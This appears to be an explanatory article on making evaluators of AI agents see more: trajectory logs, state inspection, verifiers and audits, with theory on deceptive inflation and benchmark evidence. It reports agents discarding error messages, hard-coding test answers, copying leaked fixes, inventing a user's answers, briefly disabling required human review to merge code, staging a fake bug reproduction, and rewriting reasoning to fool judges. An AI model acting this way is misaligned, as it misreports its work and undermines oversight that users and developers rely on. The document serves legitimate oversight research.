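# Widening what evaluators can see: logs, state checks, verifiable rewards, audits and held-out ground truth

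## What a grader sees and why a partial view rewards appearances

An AI agent is a system, usually a language model with access to tools, that carries out a task over many steps. It runs commands, edits files and searches the web, then hands over a result for a grader to score. The grader rarely sees the whole run. It may be a person who reads the closing message, a program that runs a few tests, or a second language model that gets a summary because the full record is too long. Developers use these scores to compare agents and also to train them. Training makes high-scoring behavior more likely, so if appearing to succeed scores as well as succeeding, the agent learns to do both.

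The natural response is to let the grader see more, which is commonly done in five ways. Full trajectory logs show the grader the agent's whole sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results. Environment inspection checks the files, databases and running programs that the agent was supposed to change, after the run is over. Rewards computed by programs replace the grader's impression with the output of a verifier, which is code that accepts or rejects the work. Random deep audits put a lot of effort into finding the truth about a small sample of the work. Held-out ground truth is a set of correct answers, tests or outcomes that the agent cannot see and that do not set its ordinary reward. Whether any of these helps depends on how the grader's view, the grader's beliefs and the training signal are related.

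### How scores become behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its parameters so that actions followed by high rewards become more frequent. The rule it uses to pick actions is called its policy. Anything the reward leaves out does not influence the policy.

For many tasks nobody can write the reward as a formula, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgments instead. A person picks the better of two outputs. A separate model learns from many such choices to predict what people will prefer, and the main system trains against those predictions. Developers have fine-tuned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama 2 with RLHF or variants of it. In coding and mathematics, a verifier can often replace the person.

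Training uses measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as user ratings for helpfulness and passing tests for working code. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) defines reward hacking as the pursuit of an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly on such a measure but is not the intended behaviour. In one early case, a simulated boat drove in circles collecting power-ups and never finished its race. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts another, in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched a video and sometimes gave positive feedback because the hand seemed to be holding the ball when it was only in front of it. The camera angle alone was enough to mislead them, though they were honest and the training algorithm worked as designed.

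Telling a model not to hack its reward has not worked well. Rogero reprints a 2025 table from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, in which a model hacked the reward in 80% of runs under the original prompt, 70% when the prompt asked it not to reward hack, and 95% when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer likely intended. The differences between prompts may mean little, but the rate was high under all of them, which is a reason to improve what the grader can see rather than reword the prompt.

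### Six kinds of appearance gaming

Appearance gaming is behaviour that raises the grader's score without a matching rise in the value of the work. There are at least six kinds.

| Kind | What the agent does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concealed failure | Hides or omits evidence that something went wrong | It sends a failed installer's error messages to a destination that discards them. |
| False completion claim | Reports work as done or tested when it was not | It writes that all tests pass without having run them. |
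| Work for show | Pays a real cost only to look good to the grader | It prints pages of progress output that the user would rather not have. |
| Check-specific shortcut | Produces output that passes the check as written without doing the task | It hard-codes the answers that the tests expect. |
| Tampering | Alters the check, its inputs or the evidence it reads | It rewrites a verification function so that the function always returns true. |
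| Persuasive error | Presents a wrong result that convinces a grader who has all the evidence in front of them | It offers a proof with a false step that the reader cannot find. |

Most of these have been documented outside thought experiments. Rogero collects cases of agents that hard-coded solutions to automated tests or exploited the tests themselves, and cites an analysis of real coding sessions in which the research organisation Transluce found high rates of lying about task success. Lang and Forré point to an experiment in which a language model modified a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, leading the evaluator to believe a checklist was complete. That run involved both tampering and a false completion claim. Such mixtures are common enough that the six kinds are more useful for describing cases than for sorting them into separate categories.

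Showing the grader the missing error message exposes a concealed failure, but more evidence doesn't correct a persuasive error, because the grader already had all the evidence it needed.

### A model of a grader with a partial view

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe the problem in RLHF with a simple mathematical model.

The world passes through a sequence of states, s = s₀, s₁, …, s_T. Each state has a true reward R, and the return G(s) is the sum of the rewards along the sequence, possibly with later rewards discounted. A policy π makes some sequences more likely than others, and a good policy has a high average return, J(π).

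The agent sees the states. The grader sees only an observation of each state, and O(s) denotes the resulting sequence of observations. From an observation sequence o the grader forms a belief B(s | o), a probability for every state sequence that might lie behind it. The belief can come from careful Bayesian reasoning or from a hunch, since the results do not depend on its origin. What a run looks like it is worth is then the average of G over the possibilities, weighted by the belief. With the beliefs arranged as a matrix B, that average is (B·G)(o), and the return that the grader perceives in a run s is

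G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)).

J_obs(π) is the average of G_obs over the runs that policy π produces.

In the model, a grader comparing two runs is more likely to prefer the one with the higher perceived return, and does so more reliably the larger the difference. Lang and colleagues concede that real people do not choose this way, but they consider the assumption generous and expect practice to be at least as bad. The standard RLHF algorithm treats the choices as if the grader had seen the states themselves. Given enough comparisons, it recovers G_obs up to an irrelevant constant and therefore trains the policy to maximise J_obs. Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant that skips the separate reward model, optimises the same objective.

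The grader can be wrong about a run in two directions. The overestimation error is the amount by which perceived return exceeds true return, E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short, E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)). Write Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) for their averages under a policy. Two definitions follow, both relative to a reference policy, which here is the truly best one:

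- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher Ē⁺ than the reference and also a higher J_obs. It scores better while the grader overestimates it more.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower Ē⁻ than the reference but also a lower J. It corrects the grader's undue pessimism and pays for this in real value.

The second notion, which is less familiar, formally describes work done for show. Lang and colleagues illustrate it with a doctoral student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. Fifteen minutes is enough to cover last week's work, which leaves the rest for next steps. If the student spends the whole hour on last week, the advisor is better informed but the project suffers. Neither definition refers to intentions, so an agent that stumbled on a flattering habit counts as much as one that planned it.

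### Why one of the two must appear

The central result, their Theorem 4.5, assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning that the same state always looks the same to the grader. Under this assumption, a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J shows deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, relative to any policy that is best by J but not by J_obs.

The proof is short enough to give in full. In any single run one of the two errors is zero and the other equals the gap between perceived and true return, so E⁺ minus E⁻ is always G_obs minus G. Averaged over a policy's runs, this becomes

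Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

The policy that training picks has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so J_obs − J is larger for it. Because this difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, the picked policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower J is overjustification.

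Only the claim that RLHF ends up maximising J_obs relies on determinism; the subtraction argument does not. If the same state can look different on different occasions, the comparisons blend several choice probabilities, and the algorithm can no longer recover G_obs from them exactly.

The theorem is conditional and does not show that a partial view always does harm, because the policy that looks best may also be the best. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates it in a form useful for thinking about remedies. If a policy's evaluation error is defined as J_obs − J, an inferior policy can rank first only if its error exceeds the best policy's by at least as much as its true return falls short. A remedy therefore works if it keeps that difference in error smaller than the loss in true return, even if the grader still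 makes mistakes.

### When hiding an error pays

Lang and colleagues work through two deliberately small examples in which an agent installs software and the grader reads the log of its commands' output.

In the first, the agent should install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. Installing the drivers is worth 1. Installing CUDA is worth another 10 if it succeeds, which happens with probability p, and subtracts 5 if it fails. If the agent runs the installer normally, the log shows success or failure. The agent can also append `2>/dev/null` to the command, which discards error messages, so the log still shows a success but has no trace of a failure. The user dislikes hidden failures, so each one subtracts a further r. The agent may also stop after installing the drivers.

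If a log includes the drivers but has no entry for CUDA, either the agent stopped or it tried, failed and hid the failure. Let p_H be the probability that the grader assigns to the agent hiding a failure. With r = 1, p = 0.5 and p_H = 0.5, the expected returns are as follows.

| What the agent does after the drivers | True return | Return the grader perceives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
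| Installs CUDA, errors logged | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA, errors discarded | 3 | 4.5 |

The honest installation has the highest true return, but the one that discards errors gets the highest score. The difference comes from the runs that fail. A logged failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4, and the grader scores it correctly. A hidden failure has a return of −5, but the grader sees only a silent log and thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped, which has a return of 1. It therefore gives the average, −2. Hiding raises the score of each failed run by 2 points and lowers its true return by 1. In the terms of Li and colleagues, the evaluation error favours the hiding policy by 1.5, which is more than the 0.5 it loses in true return.

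For general values, the silent log looks worth 1 − p_H(5 + r) and the logged failure −4, so hiding pays exactly when

p_H < 5/(5 + r).

The more the grader minds hidden failures (the higher r is), the less suspicion it takes to deter the agent from hiding them. With r = 1, the agent stops hiding failures only if the grader is more than 5/6 (about 83%) sure that silence means a hidden failure. This threshold falls to one half with r = 5 and to one fifth with r = 20. With r = 0, the grader does not mind hidden failures at all and never deters them.

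Suspicion helps, but even a very suspicious grader can reward the wrong behavior. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten. An attempt is worth making only if p exceeds 1/3, so the agent should stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. But a grader with p_H = 0.9 sees no CUDA output, concludes that the agent is probably hiding a failed attempt, and estimates the return at −4.4. If the agent instead attempts the installation in full view, the expected return is −2.5, and the grader sees it accurately. The agent therefore runs an installer that fails nine times in ten, just to show that it isn't running it secretly. This is overjustification, and it lowers the expected return by 3.5.

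Changing the grader's level of suspicion, p_H, would not fix this case. Stopping always leaves the ambiguous log. An attempt with discarded errors leaves the same log when it fails and a visible success when it works. The grader therefore rates the attempt higher on average than stopping, as long as success is possible.

### When needless output pays

In the second example, the agent installs Python (worth 1) and then may try to install NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. The paper's figures amount to 5 for a successful NumPy installation and −1 for a failed one. By default, the installer prints nothing on success and an error on failure. With the flag `--verbose`, it prints a long report on success, which annoys the user and subtracts r from the total. Unlike in the first example, silence about NumPy means either that the installation succeeded or that the agent never tried it. Let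 p_D be the grader's trust, meaning the probability it assigns to success when it sees this silence.

With p = 0.5 and r = 1:

| What the agent does after Python | True return | Perceived, trust 0.1 | Perceived, trust 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stops | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Installs NumPy quietly | 3 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Installs NumPy with verbose output | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A distrustful grader gets the long log that nobody wanted. A trusting grader gets no NumPy, because silence already earns most of the credit and an attempt could produce a visible error. The switch between the two comes at

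q = (p(6 − r) − 1)/5,

which is 0.3 for these numbers. Below it the agent pays for verbose output, and above it the agent does nothing. At p = 0.9 the threshold rises to 0.7, so a more reliable installer widens the range of distrust over which needless output pays.

The quiet installation, which is what the user wants, wins at no level of trust. When it works it leaves the same log as doing nothing, and when it fails it leaves a worse one. (By the letter of the definitions, the agent that stops shows overjustification as well as deceptive inflation: nobody ever underestimates it, and it delivers less. The formal term is a little wider than the everyday idea of working for show.)

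Another of the paper's examples makes the same point more simply. There are three possible outcomes, a, b and c. The grader cannot tell b from c, and c is the best, though an attempt at c occasionally ends in a. If the grader ranks the shared appearance of b and c above a, training selects b, because b produces that appearance every time. If the grader ranks a higher, training selects a. No way of scoring appearances leads to c, so better judgement does not help unless the grader can also tell b from c.

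Lang and colleagues also ran the two installation examples as experiments with a simulated grader, varying the penalty and the belief while holding p at 0.5. In the CUDA example, the learned behaviour switched exactly at the formula's threshold. In the NumPy example, it matched the theory in all but four settings, where the agent used verbose output although the theory predicted that it would stop. Because the simulated grader followed the model's own equations, the agreement confirms the derivation but doesn't show how often real graders hold beliefs in the dangerous range.

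### Correcting for the blind spot

If a developer knows that the grader sees only part of the run, training could account for that. In the robot hand example, if the developer knows the evaluator believed the ball was in the hand, the positive feedback is evidence that the evaluator likes grasping. Training should then attribute the feedback to grasping instead of hovering.

Lang and colleagues tested this in their two examples. They gave the learning algorithm the grader's belief matrix B, had it infer the rewards that would explain the grader's choices under those beliefs, and computed the best policy for the inferred rewards. For each result, all ten training runs agreed.

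| Task and success probability | Grader's belief | Standard RLHF | Training that takes account of B | Truly best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUDA, 0.5 | Suspicion 0.5 | Discards errors | Discards errors | Logs errors |
| CUDA, 0.1 | Suspicion 0.9 | Installs, logs errors | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy, 0.5 | Trust 0.9 | Stops | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy, 0.5 | Trust 0.1 | Installs verbosely | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

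Standard RLHF was wrong in all four cases, and modelling the partial view fixed three of them. The authors attribute one of these fixes, for the CUDA installation with a 10% chance of success, to luck, because their theory also allowed a wrong answer there.

That room is what they call the ambiguity. Even with unlimited feedback and perfect knowledge of the grader's beliefs, some differences in value never show up in any comparison. In the CUDA example a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors. Suppose the grader thinks the two equally likely on seeing a success. Then one could add 100 to the value of success with error messages discarded, subtract 100 from the value of success with error messages logged, and the grader would make exactly the same choices as before. A learner that happens to settle on those values will discard errors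 with conviction. In general, feedback is compatible with every return function of the form

G + G′ + c, where G′ ∈ ker B ∩ im Γ

and c is a constant. Here ker B, the kernel of B, contains the changes in return that average out to zero under every belief the grader might form. The other set, im Γ, contains the return functions that can arise from adding up rewards state by state. A change that belongs to both is possible and invisible. In the NumPy example only the zero change does, which is why correction worked there at both levels of trust.

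The method also needs B, which nobody has for real graders. Beliefs differ from person to person, and people do not hold probabilities over entire histories of a computer. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed B cause only small errors in the inferred returns. They also give an ambiguous case in which some of the compatible return functions lead to policies even worse than those from uncorrected training. In a preliminary proposal, Lang and Forré try to make the approach more realistic by describing beliefs with a limited number of features, such as whether the ball is in the hand, and suggest that large pretrained models could supply a usable stand-in for the grader's beliefs. Li and colleagues object that hand-specified belief models do not carry over to the open-ended exchanges of language agents. For now, letting graders see more looks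 more practical than modelling their beliefs about what they cannot see.

### What full observation does, and what it needs

If the grader sees every state and knows that it does, the observation of a run is the run itself, the belief puts all its weight on what actually happened, and B is the identity matrix. Its kernel contains only zero, so there is no ambiguity and the feedback determines the return function up to a constant. G_obs equals G, both errors are zero, and J_obs equals J. In the CUDA example, a hidden failure then scores −5 and a logged one −4, so the agent loses a point by hiding the failure.

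A grader may need much less than a full view. Suppose the grader of the CUDA task also learns whether the agent ever started the installer. The grader can then tell stopping from hiding a failure. The two kinds of success still look alike, but they have the same value, so confusing them doesn't distort what standard RLHF rewards. To be useful, a wider view only has to let the grader separate outcomes that differ in value.

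The condition requires the grader to interpret the run correctly as well as see it. Lang and Forré separate these two requirements, since a grader may have the complete trajectory and still be unable to tell which features that trajectory has. In their example, a grader can read every line of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture but may lack the competence to decide whether the proof is correct. In the notation above, O hides nothing and B is still wrong, which is how an error can persuade a grader who sees the whole run.

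A grader who is right throughout training may also be wrong in situations that training didn't cover. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes evaluators that observe the truth directly from evaluators that have to guess it. If a guessing evaluator has this flaw, training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator's verdicts instead of an honest agent, because both get the same scores during training.

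Lang and colleagues' original model is also limited by its assumption that the grader's observations depend on the state of the world and not directly on what the agent does or says. The model can still represent discarded error messages, because the paper treats a hidden failure as a separate state with its own (empty) log entry. But it excludes, as the paper acknowledges, an agent that manages somebody's savings and assures them that the balance is growing. So false completion claims, which are probably the easiest kind of appearance gaming, fall outside the theorem as it stands. Other formalisms include them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies games between a human and an AI assistant in which the human's observations depend on the actions of both. Li and colleagues define the observation as a function of the agent's actions as well as the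 states, and their inequality still holds because it depends only on subtraction.

### Evidence has to reach the belief

In this model, more evidence affects training only by changing what the grader believes about a run. That changes the perceived return, which changes what training reinforces. A wider view therefore removes an incentive only where it changes the grader's belief. In an extreme case from the paper, a perfectly rational grader who already knew the agent's policy would give correct feedback on average without observing anything, because they would start with the right belief.

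Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, reaches the same condition without probabilities. Mahran groups the cases an evaluator cannot tell apart and observes that the evaluator must give every case in a group the same verdict. This argument doesn't depend on the evaluator having beliefs, so it covers verifiers and language-model graders as well as people. It implies that another monitor improves the evaluation only if it separates two cases that no existing monitor separates. Five monitors that all read the agent's closing message can therefore be no more useful than one. It also implies that a pass from an evaluator too coarse for its task looks exactly like a pass from an adequate one.

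The same chain shows why evidence that nobody reads has no effect. O(s) includes only what the grader reads, even if the software that runs the agent writes more to disk. If that software stores ten thousand lines and the grader reads the last thirty, O(s) is those thirty lines. The grader's beliefs depend only on them, the thresholds for hiding an error don't change, and training reinforces the same behavior as it would if the other 9,970 lines didn't exist.

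## Logging everything the agent did

Most agents run in a loop where a language model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as everything around that loop. The harness supplies the tools, executes the calls, passes errors back to the model and decides when the run ends. Since all the agent's actions go through the harness, it can keep a full record of them, called the trajectory log. Keeping this log is easier than getting a grader to read it properly.

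### What a log contains and who writes each part

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) stores every message, tool call and tool result as a separate event with its own identifier, and links each call to its result with a shared identifier. A fuller log also includes timing, exit status, file changes and the reasoning text the model writes before it acts. The value of each part as evidence depends on who or what wrote it.

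| Part of the log | Who writes it | What it can establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages to the user | The agent | What the agent told the user |
| Reasoning text | The agent | What the agent wrote while working, which may not be why it acted |
| Tool calls | The agent composes them; the harness records them | Which actions the agent attempted, and in what order |
| Tool results | The tool or program that ran; the harness copies them | What came back to the agent |
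| Timing and exit status | The harness | How long each step took and how the run ended |
| File changes | The harness, by comparing copies from before and after | What differs at the end |

The agent's closing summary is poor evidence because training shapes it directly. An agent can learn to end every run with "all tests pass", whether or not it ran any, since writing the sentence takes no effort. Training doesn't change the harness, so to get a passing test into the harness's record, the agent has to run something that prints a pass. Often the easiest way to do that is to make the code work.

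An agent's summary can also be wrong when nothing rewards deception. Li, Zhou and colleagues compared runs of the same tasks under different harnesses and found that many failures came at the end, when the agent took its own check as proof that it had finished. A submission also omits much of what the harness records. nilenso's *Reference Tables* cover 2,920 runs by four models from 2025 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. In 530 of them, the agent submitted a patch (a set of code changes) and the harness also recorded an error condition, such as a timeout, that a grader who received only the patch would not have known about.

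In the CUDA example, a harness log would include the instruction to discard error messages, so evaluators could tell a hidden failure from an installation the agent never attempted.

The harness reliably records which command ran and what text came back, but not whether that text is true. If the agent writes a program that prints "success" and then runs it, the log will show "success" whether or not the task succeeded. The harness's design can also leave gaps. One of the harnesses that Li, Zhou and colleagues tested sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs were blocked on a final command that never returned and produced no signal.

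### How a grader works through a long log

Sanayei and colleagues built a grader, Sauron, that reads both the log and the final state of the environment. In their running example, a personal assistant receives the request "Track my February spending and update my house-fund report." The agent's entire reply is "Done—report updated," but the run produced 51 logged events, 19 of them tool calls, and several changes to stored data. Sauron grades the run in six steps.

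1. It starts from a rubric, a written list of criteria. This task has 30. One requires the stored savings goal to be $20,000, another requires the Amazon total in the report to match the account data, and a third requires the agent to have consulted the Chase bank account before reporting the total.
2. A small language model groups criteria that probably need the same evidence and writes a short summary of the run. The summary tells later steps where to look, but it never counts as evidence.
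3. For each group, a second model, the investigator, searches the log and the stored files. The full log stays outside the model's input. By default a search returns at most 20 matches, and opening an event returns its first 6,000 characters, after which the investigator can ask for more.
4. The investigator states what it has found as separate claims, each with a type and an exact location, such as an event number or the path to a stored value.
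5. Software fetches the material at that location. If the claim is exact, a program compares it with the stored value. If it needs interpretation, it goes to a separate model call that sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's earlier reasoning can't influence the answer. Claims that fail go back with a reason.
6. The investigator proposes a verdict on each criterion, and a final check accepts it only if verified claims support it. The verdict is stored with a receipt that lists those claims.

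In the example, the savings goal was correct and the agent had checked the Chase account in time. But the report gave the Amazon total as $1,147, while the account data the agent had retrieved added up to $1,832.48. The agent's reply was true, since it had updated the report, but a grader can find the error only by comparing the saved report with the data in the log.

Claims that something did *not* happen need more care. A search with no matches doesn't prove absence, because the search may have used the wrong words or covered only part of the log. To establish that the agent never called a certain tool, Sauron checks every recorded call. Even if the agent never called the email tool, though, it could still have sent an email with a script. If Sauron runs out of budget before it can decide whether a criterion was met, it marks the criterion as unmet and notes that evidence was missing.

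### How much the log adds

Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron with four existing graders on 100 runs of a personal assistant built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. All five graders used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rubrics contained 2,586 criteria. Two people with access to everything judged each criterion, agreed on 95% and found about 30% unmet. The table shows each grader's F1 score for finding unmet criteria, which combines the share of its "unmet" verdicts that were correct with the share of unmet criteria that it caught. A perfect score is 1. Process criteria concern what the agent did along the way, and outcome criteria concern the result.

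| Grader | What it can inspect besides the reply | F1, all criteria | F1, process | F1, outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sauron | Final state and log | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Archipelago | Changes to the state | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Autorubric | Nothing | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and log | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

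Graders clearly need to see more than the reply, but access doesn't guarantee good grading. The worst grader overall, Agent-as-a-Judge, could inspect as much as the best one. It was designed for code-generation tasks and follows a fixed procedure for finding evidence. Because the graders differ in more than access, the table is only a rough guide to what the log contributes. Sanayei and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by taking the log away from Sauron and changing nothing else. On a set of 860 criteria, this lowered F1 by 0.15, far more than any other change they tried. Switching off the checking of claims lowered it by 0.03.

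Gandalf's 0.90 on process criteria looks surprisingly good for a grader that never sees the process. Some actions leave marks in the final state, and a grader can guess at others from the agent's reply, as long as the reply is accurate. To test what happens when it isn't, Sanayei and colleagues built 637 pairs of runs. One run in each pair contained a planted fault, such as a claim about an action the agent never took or a successful tool call deleted from the record, and the other was a clean control. They also gave the log to Autorubric and Gandalf, two of the three graders that normally work without it.

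| Grader | Reads the log | Faults detected | False alarms on clean runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autorubric | No | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric | Yes | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf | No | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf | Yes | 74% | 7% |
| Sauron | Yes | 97% | 2% |

Without the log, Gandalf was barely better than chance and Autorubric was worse than chance. Both became useful when given the log. Sauron still had an advantage, which was especially large where the log and the final state disagreed, for example when an action appeared to succeed but changed nothing. A grader can find such cases only by reading the state as well.

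These results come from Scale AI, which developed Sauron. Every run in the two tests came from one agent in one domain, and the researchers planted the faults. They acknowledge that the tests don't show how Sauron would perform against an agent trained to exploit it, and they have not yet used it to supply rewards in training.

Sanayei and colleagues also reviewed all 65 criteria on which Sauron and the human judges disagreed. In 62, they agreed on the facts but not on what the criterion required, usually because Sauron interpreted it more strictly. Once a grader can find the evidence, vague criteria become the main source of disagreement, and a longer log doesn't make them clearer.

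### Passing runs that had looked up the answer

SWE-bench Pro shows how much an outcome check can miss. According to OpenAI, its tasks come from the history of real software repositories. The agent must write code that passes new tests without breaking what already worked. On the 731 public tasks, the pass rate of frontier models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But many of these repositories are public, so an agent may be able to find the accepted solution to a task by searching the web.

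In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how the company Cursor used a model to audit the logs of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditing model received each run's problem statement and full trajectory, but not whether the run had passed. It classified each run by whether the agent had retrieved a known solution or worked one out, and it classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix.

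According to the auditor, in 57% of all runs the agent found the accepted change or the corrected file on the public web and copied it nearly word for word. In 9%, it searched the repository's own history, which mistakenly included the later change that fixed the bug. One agent found a copy of the benchmark online that exposed the hidden tests and the reference solution. Another obtained the hidden test files and hard-coded the error message they checked for. All of these runs received the same passing result as original work.

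Cursor then closed the two main routes by removing the repository history before each run and blocking network access except for downloading software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. An older model, Opus 4.6, lost less than one point.

If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes were retrieved, then about 55 of every 100 tasks ended in a retrieved pass. The score would have dropped to about 32% if the agent had been unable to solve any of those tasks itself. It dropped to 73%, so the agent could apparently have solved most of them without looking up the answer, unless it found leaks that Cursor had not closed. A log can show how the agent reached its answer, but finding out what it would have done without the shortcut requires rerunning the task with the shortcut removed.

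Cursor sells coding tools, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, naming Cursor's own as an example. But the score of Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, fell more than any other model's in the SWE-bench Pro comparison, a result the company would be unlikely to invent. A more serious weakness is that a model made all the judgments about retrieval, and Jain doesn't report how often human readers agreed with it. The drop in scores doesn't depend on those judgments, but it does depend on the prompts. Agents attempted more shortcuts when told to keep working without stopping.

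Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes the same problem. A model's SWE-bench Pro score rose by 20% over a weekend of reinforcement learning, to about 64%, without a matching gain on other benchmarks. The agent had been finding the reference solutions in the repository history, and because this earned reward, training was teaching it to do so. After Poolside fixed this, a review of sample runs revealed further exploits. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a separate re-check by researchers at three Chinese institutions. After they closed the leaks, the score of one of the highest-ranked models fell by 21.48 points.

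Whether looking up a fix counts as gaming depends on the task. A programmer who finds that someone has already fixed a bug should usually copy the fix. On a benchmark meant to test whether the agent can repair the bug itself, copying the fix is a shortcut that passes the check without demonstrating that ability. The log records the search in both cases, so the grader has to know the task's purpose to tell whether the search was gaming.

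### Overselling and weakened review in ordinary work

Agents also misreport their work outside benchmarks. In August 2026, Transluce published a study of 8,600 coding sessions from its own use and from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents. The study looked for overselling, in which the agent leads a reasonable user to believe that the work is better, more complete or better verified than the evidence in the transcript supports. It also looked for monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens a review or a check on its work without the user's permission.

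A language model, Claude Opus 5, read each transcript following a written procedure. For overselling, it first collected the agent's claims about its work, then checked whether the transcript contained the corresponding tool output. If the agent claimed that the tests passed, for example, there should be an earlier test run. Finally, it discarded cases in which the agent had disclosed the specific gap or the exaggeration didn't matter. When it flagged a case as severe, meaning blatant or with serious consequences, GPT-5.6 Sol argued against the verdict and could overturn it. The researchers read samples of the results themselves to refine the instructions.

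In ordinary use, severe monitor evasion appeared in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. Coding agents run a great many sessions, so even low rates can mean many cases. But these rates are rough. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules that the agent could break, and many sessions had no review process to weaken. Different models also worked on different tasks, so the results can't be used to rank them.

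Two of the cases show what a log adds. In one, an agent was supposed to ask a user sixteen questions about a planned feature and save the answers for other agents to follow. The tool for asking was broken and returned an empty response every time. The agent invented sixteen answers, wrote them into the file as the user's decisions and presented a summary. The user noticed only because they didn't remember being asked anything. The log shows that the tool returned an empty response to every question for which the agent recorded a specific decision.

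In the other case, a repository required a human review before anyone could merge new code into the main version. The agent switched off the requirement, merged its code, and switched the requirement back on. It told the user only that the automatic checks had passed and that it was merging. Someone who inspected the settings afterwards would have found nothing wrong, and only the log showed that the requirement had been off for a few seconds.

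### What readers miss

A grader can see the whole log and still miss the problem. Sanayei and colleagues also tested Sauron on TRAIL, a set of 148 logs in which people had marked 841 real agent errors. Sauron had to locate each error and identify its kind. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it found 73% of the marked locations in logs from general question-answering tasks but only 43% in logs from software tasks. It got both the location and the kind of error right for 44% in the question-answering logs and 10% in the software logs. The other graders did worse. Checking a log against a named criterion is evidently much easier than reading it for anything that might be wrong.

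Omissions are particularly hard to detect. In the Transluce study, the judge could find a false statement by comparing it with the nearby output, but it had to go through the entire transcript to establish that an agent had skipped a required review. Partly for this reason, the researchers chose not to measure laziness. They also found that a transcript often isn't enough to determine how much a lapse mattered. Without the rest of the code, for example, nobody can tell whether a skipped test would have caught anything.

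Longer logs make this worse. Sanayei and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models become less accurate as their input grows and as the relevant passage moves towards the middle. Their method, which fetches small pieces of the log on demand, is one way to address this. When they put the full log into Sauron's input instead, F1 rose by 0.01 and the cost tripled. So a strong model can manage without such a method when reading about 50 events, but reading the full log costs more. Targeted queries save less when the grader has to rule out a whole category of error across the log.

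### Text written for the reader

Once graders read logs, anything the agent writes in them can affect its score. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking a coding agent to reproduce a bug. The agent produced a convincing video in which a feature worked before a code change and failed after it. Luu felt something was off, tried to reproduce the bug by hand, and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to stage the failure. A log of the agent's commands would show it building the fake environment, but only a reader suspicious enough of the video to check the log would see this.

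Narration is an easier way to influence a reader. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested its effect in isolation, using 800 recorded runs of agents doing tasks on websites. Each step consists of a screenshot or other observation, the agent's reasoning text and its action. The researchers had a model rewrite the reasoning at every step and left the observations and actions unchanged, so any change in a judge's verdict must come from the narration.

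In one run, the agent was asked to book a hotel package from 30 March but clicked on 31 March. The rewritten reasoning included claims that the agent had selected 30 March and that the system had confirmed the date. The judge had correctly failed the original run, but it passed the version with the rewritten reasoning, even though the wrong date was still visible in the evidence.

The experiment measured how often each of nine judge models passed a failed run. Fabricated progress had the largest effect, raising the rate of wrong passes by 20 to 30 percentage points with GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V as judges. Sounding more confident raised the rate by 5 to 10 points, and sounding careful and reflective had a smaller effect. Models that were better at interpreting images were harder to fool, but blaming imaginary website problems in the narration still more than doubled o4-mini's rate, an increase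 of 7.5 points. A judge's accuracy on the original runs was a poor predictor of how easily the rewritten runs fooled it.

Warning judges not to trust the agent's reasoning helped somewhat. When that reasoning contained fabricated progress, the warning cut the increase in wrong passes from 7.5 points to 3 for o4-mini and from 27 to 18 for GPT-4o, but only from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B. Judges that became harder to fool often also failed more of the runs that had succeeded.

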